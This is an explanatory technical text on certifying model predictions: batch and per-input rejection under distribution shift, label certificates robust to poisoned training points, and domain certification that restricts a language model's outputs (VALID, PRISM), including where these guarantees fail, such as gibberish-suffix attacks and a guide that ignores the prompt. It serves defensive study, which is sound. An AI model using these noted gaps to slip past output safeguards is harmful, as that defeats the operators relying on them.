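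Rejecting a whole batch because of a few odd inputs is often impractical. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a version of batch rejection that tolerates some shift, and notes that methods for rejecting individual inputs can provide this tolerance. In PQ learning, the main model of individual rejection, a selector may reject at most a fraction ε of training-distribution inputs, and the probability that a test input is both accepted and misclassified must also be at most ε.

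*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient method for accepting or rejecting whole batches of inputs can be turned into an efficient method for accepting or rejecting individual inputs. Suppose a learner accepts 95% of batches of 100 training inputs but only 5% of batches of 100 test inputs. Replacing the training inputs with test inputs one at a time lowers the acceptance rate by 90 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.9 points or more. That replacement provides a way to tell single training inputs from test inputs slightly better than chance. The resulting method combines many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions, and rejects inputs in regions that contain far more test data than training data.

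The individual version still gives an average guarantee, so with ε = 5%, a selector that accepts only 5% of test inputs could be wrong on all of them. The equivalence also means that known hardness results carry over. Klivans and colleagues show that, under standard beliefs about computation, efficient batch certificates are impossible without assumptions about the training data, even for halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. This result no longer applies if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the test data.

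### Short proofs of a single label

Blum and colleagues certify the label of a single new input, assuming that the true labelling belongs to a known class of functions and that at most b training points are corrupted. A certificate is a small set of training examples. Every function in the class that makes at most b mistakes on this set gives the new input the same label, and that label is correct if the assumptions hold.

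Suppose a straight line separates the positive points in a plane from the negative ones, and the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) are positive. The point (1, 1) lies inside their triangle. Any line that leaves all three corners on the positive side also leaves (1, 1) there, so the three examples prove that its label is positive. In d dimensions, d + 1 positive examples are enough to prove the label of any point in the convex hull of the positive examples. The proof doesn't depend on distance. It would still work if the triangle were a thousand times larger, while a point just outside the triangle might have no such proof.

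Combining b + 1 certificates that share no examples allows for b corrupted points. A function with at most b mistakes makes no mistakes on at least one of the certificates, and that certificate determines the label. In the plane, six examples can therefore protect against one corruption.

A certificate can be long. If exactly one of 1,000 keys opens a lock, proving that it is the last key without trying it requires seeing the other 999 fail. A certificate may also need a lot of training data. Suppose positive training points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, and the new input is halfway between the centre and the surface. A flat cut through the input can separate off a piece with less than a millionth of the ball's volume. Until a training point falls in that piece, a linear classifier could label all the training data correctly and still label the new input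 negative. On average, it takes more than 1.7 million training points for one to fall there.

The nearest-neighbour rule is a special case where the class consists of all labellings in which inputs with different labels are more than τ apart. One uncorrupted training point within τ of the new input then proves its label. If poisoning may have corrupted up to b training points, b + 1 points within τ that share a label still certify that label as correct, because any other label would make all b + 1 wrong.

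The guarantee depends on the assumption about τ. In the earlier pixel example, a distance of 4 turned a 1 into a 7, so τ would have to be below 4. A shifted copy of the same 1 was 8.9 away and would get no certificate. A larger class of functions makes the assumption safer, but fewer inputs get certificates. A class of very flexible neural networks will usually contain two functions that fit all the training data equally well but give the new input different labels.

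### Keeping a language model on topic

Domain certification limits what a language model can output, without testing whether its input is familiar. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, introduce it for systems such as a medical chatbot that shouldn't help with tax fraud. Their method, VALID, combines a capable general model with a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The general model proposes a response, and VALID compares the probabilities the two models assign to it. If the response is too improbable under the guide, VALID discards it and tries again, up to T times, before declining to answer.

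For a response of N tokens (words or pieces of words), let G be its probability under the guide and k the chosen threshold. For every possible prompt:

probability of this response ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G

VALID releases a response only if its probability under the general model is at most 2^(kN) × G, where G is the guide's probability for that response. The chance of producing the response is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G in one attempt, and at most T times that in T attempts. The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so changing the prompt can't change G.

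For example, suppose an off-topic response has 20 tokens with an average guide probability of 0.001 per token, so G is 10⁻⁶⁰. With k = 5 and one attempt, the limit is about 10⁻³⁰. For an on-topic response with an average probability of 0.25 per token, the formula gives a number far above 1, so it imposes no restriction.

The limit applies to each response separately. At ten requests per second, a system handles about 315 million requests a year, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ allows a particular forbidden response about 0.3 times a year. Emde and colleagues suggest this limit for an operator who can tolerate one response from a forbidden set per year. But if the set contains 1,000 responses, their limits together allow about 315 a year. The number of possible off-topic responses is far larger, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't add up the limits for all of them and in practice check a finite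 sample.

*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guide with a pretrained language model fine-tuned on both permitted and off-topic text. In one version of the method, PRISM-GA, the guide learns to give off-topic text a low probability. In another, PRISM-BC, the guide is a classifier that scores the whole response. The theorem still holds with this score, provided it is positive, because the proof doesn't require the guide's values to be probabilities.

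The table shows results on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A question counts as correct if the general model chooses the right answer and the guide accepts the reference response.

| Method | No certificate | Limit of 10⁻⁵ | Limit of 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
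| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

VALID's two sets of results differ greatly, probably because Zhang and colleagues used a more varied collection of off-topic responses. The threshold must be strict enough for the worst response in the collection, so a harder collection causes more permitted responses to be rejected. The quality of an operator's certificate is therefore limited by the quality of the sample of forbidden text used to set the threshold.

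Staying on topic also doesn't make a response correct. Zhang and colleagues reversed the answers to medical questions and had a language model write convincing false explanations. PRISM-BC ranked these false responses as less acceptable than genuine answers with probability 0.924, compared with 0.998 or more for everyday off-topic conversations. The original VALID guide scored 0.801, lower than an untuned language model, which scored 0.841.

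The guide doesn't receive the prompt, which protects it from manipulation but also means it can accept an answer that doesn't fit the question. For example, a guide for tax advice would accept "Once a year" as an answer whether the question was how often to file a tax report or how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the guide can detect a change of topic.

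### What nearest-neighbour certificates would need for text

A nearest-neighbour certificate could in principle take the prompt into account, but it would need a metric under which nearby prompts call for similar responses. Edit distance doesn't work, since doses of "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by only one character. Embedding distances would need a bi-Lipschitz lower bound to rule out feature collapse. Emde and colleagues note that existing distance-based detectors for text often perform well in experiments but offer no such guarantees. The certificates they review for altered text cover small changes to a given prompt, such as a few substituted tokens.

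The certificate would also need a limit on how fast the model's responses change. A language model gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. One can measure the difference between two such distributions by the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. If this difference is at most L times the distance between the prompts, then:

probability of a forbidden response at the new prompt ≤ probability at the training prompt + L × distance

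Unlike domain certification, this bound would limit the total probability of all forbidden responses. It would have to be extremely tight to be useful for rare failures. If L × distance is 0.01, the bound allows more than 3 million expected forbidden responses in 315 million requests. Keeping the expected number below one a year would require the whole right-hand side to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁹ on average. Ordinary testing can't establish such a small probability even at the training prompts, because that would take about a billion samples per prompt with no failures.

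Finally, the training prompts would have to cover the prompts that people send, and someone would have to check the model's behaviour on each training prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but an attacker can use gibberish, and Emde and colleagues cite attacks that add a meaningless string to an ordinary request. A detector could reject every prompt without a close, checked neighbour, but it would need a metric that places the many ways of asking the same harmless question close together while still separating "5 mg" from "50 mg".
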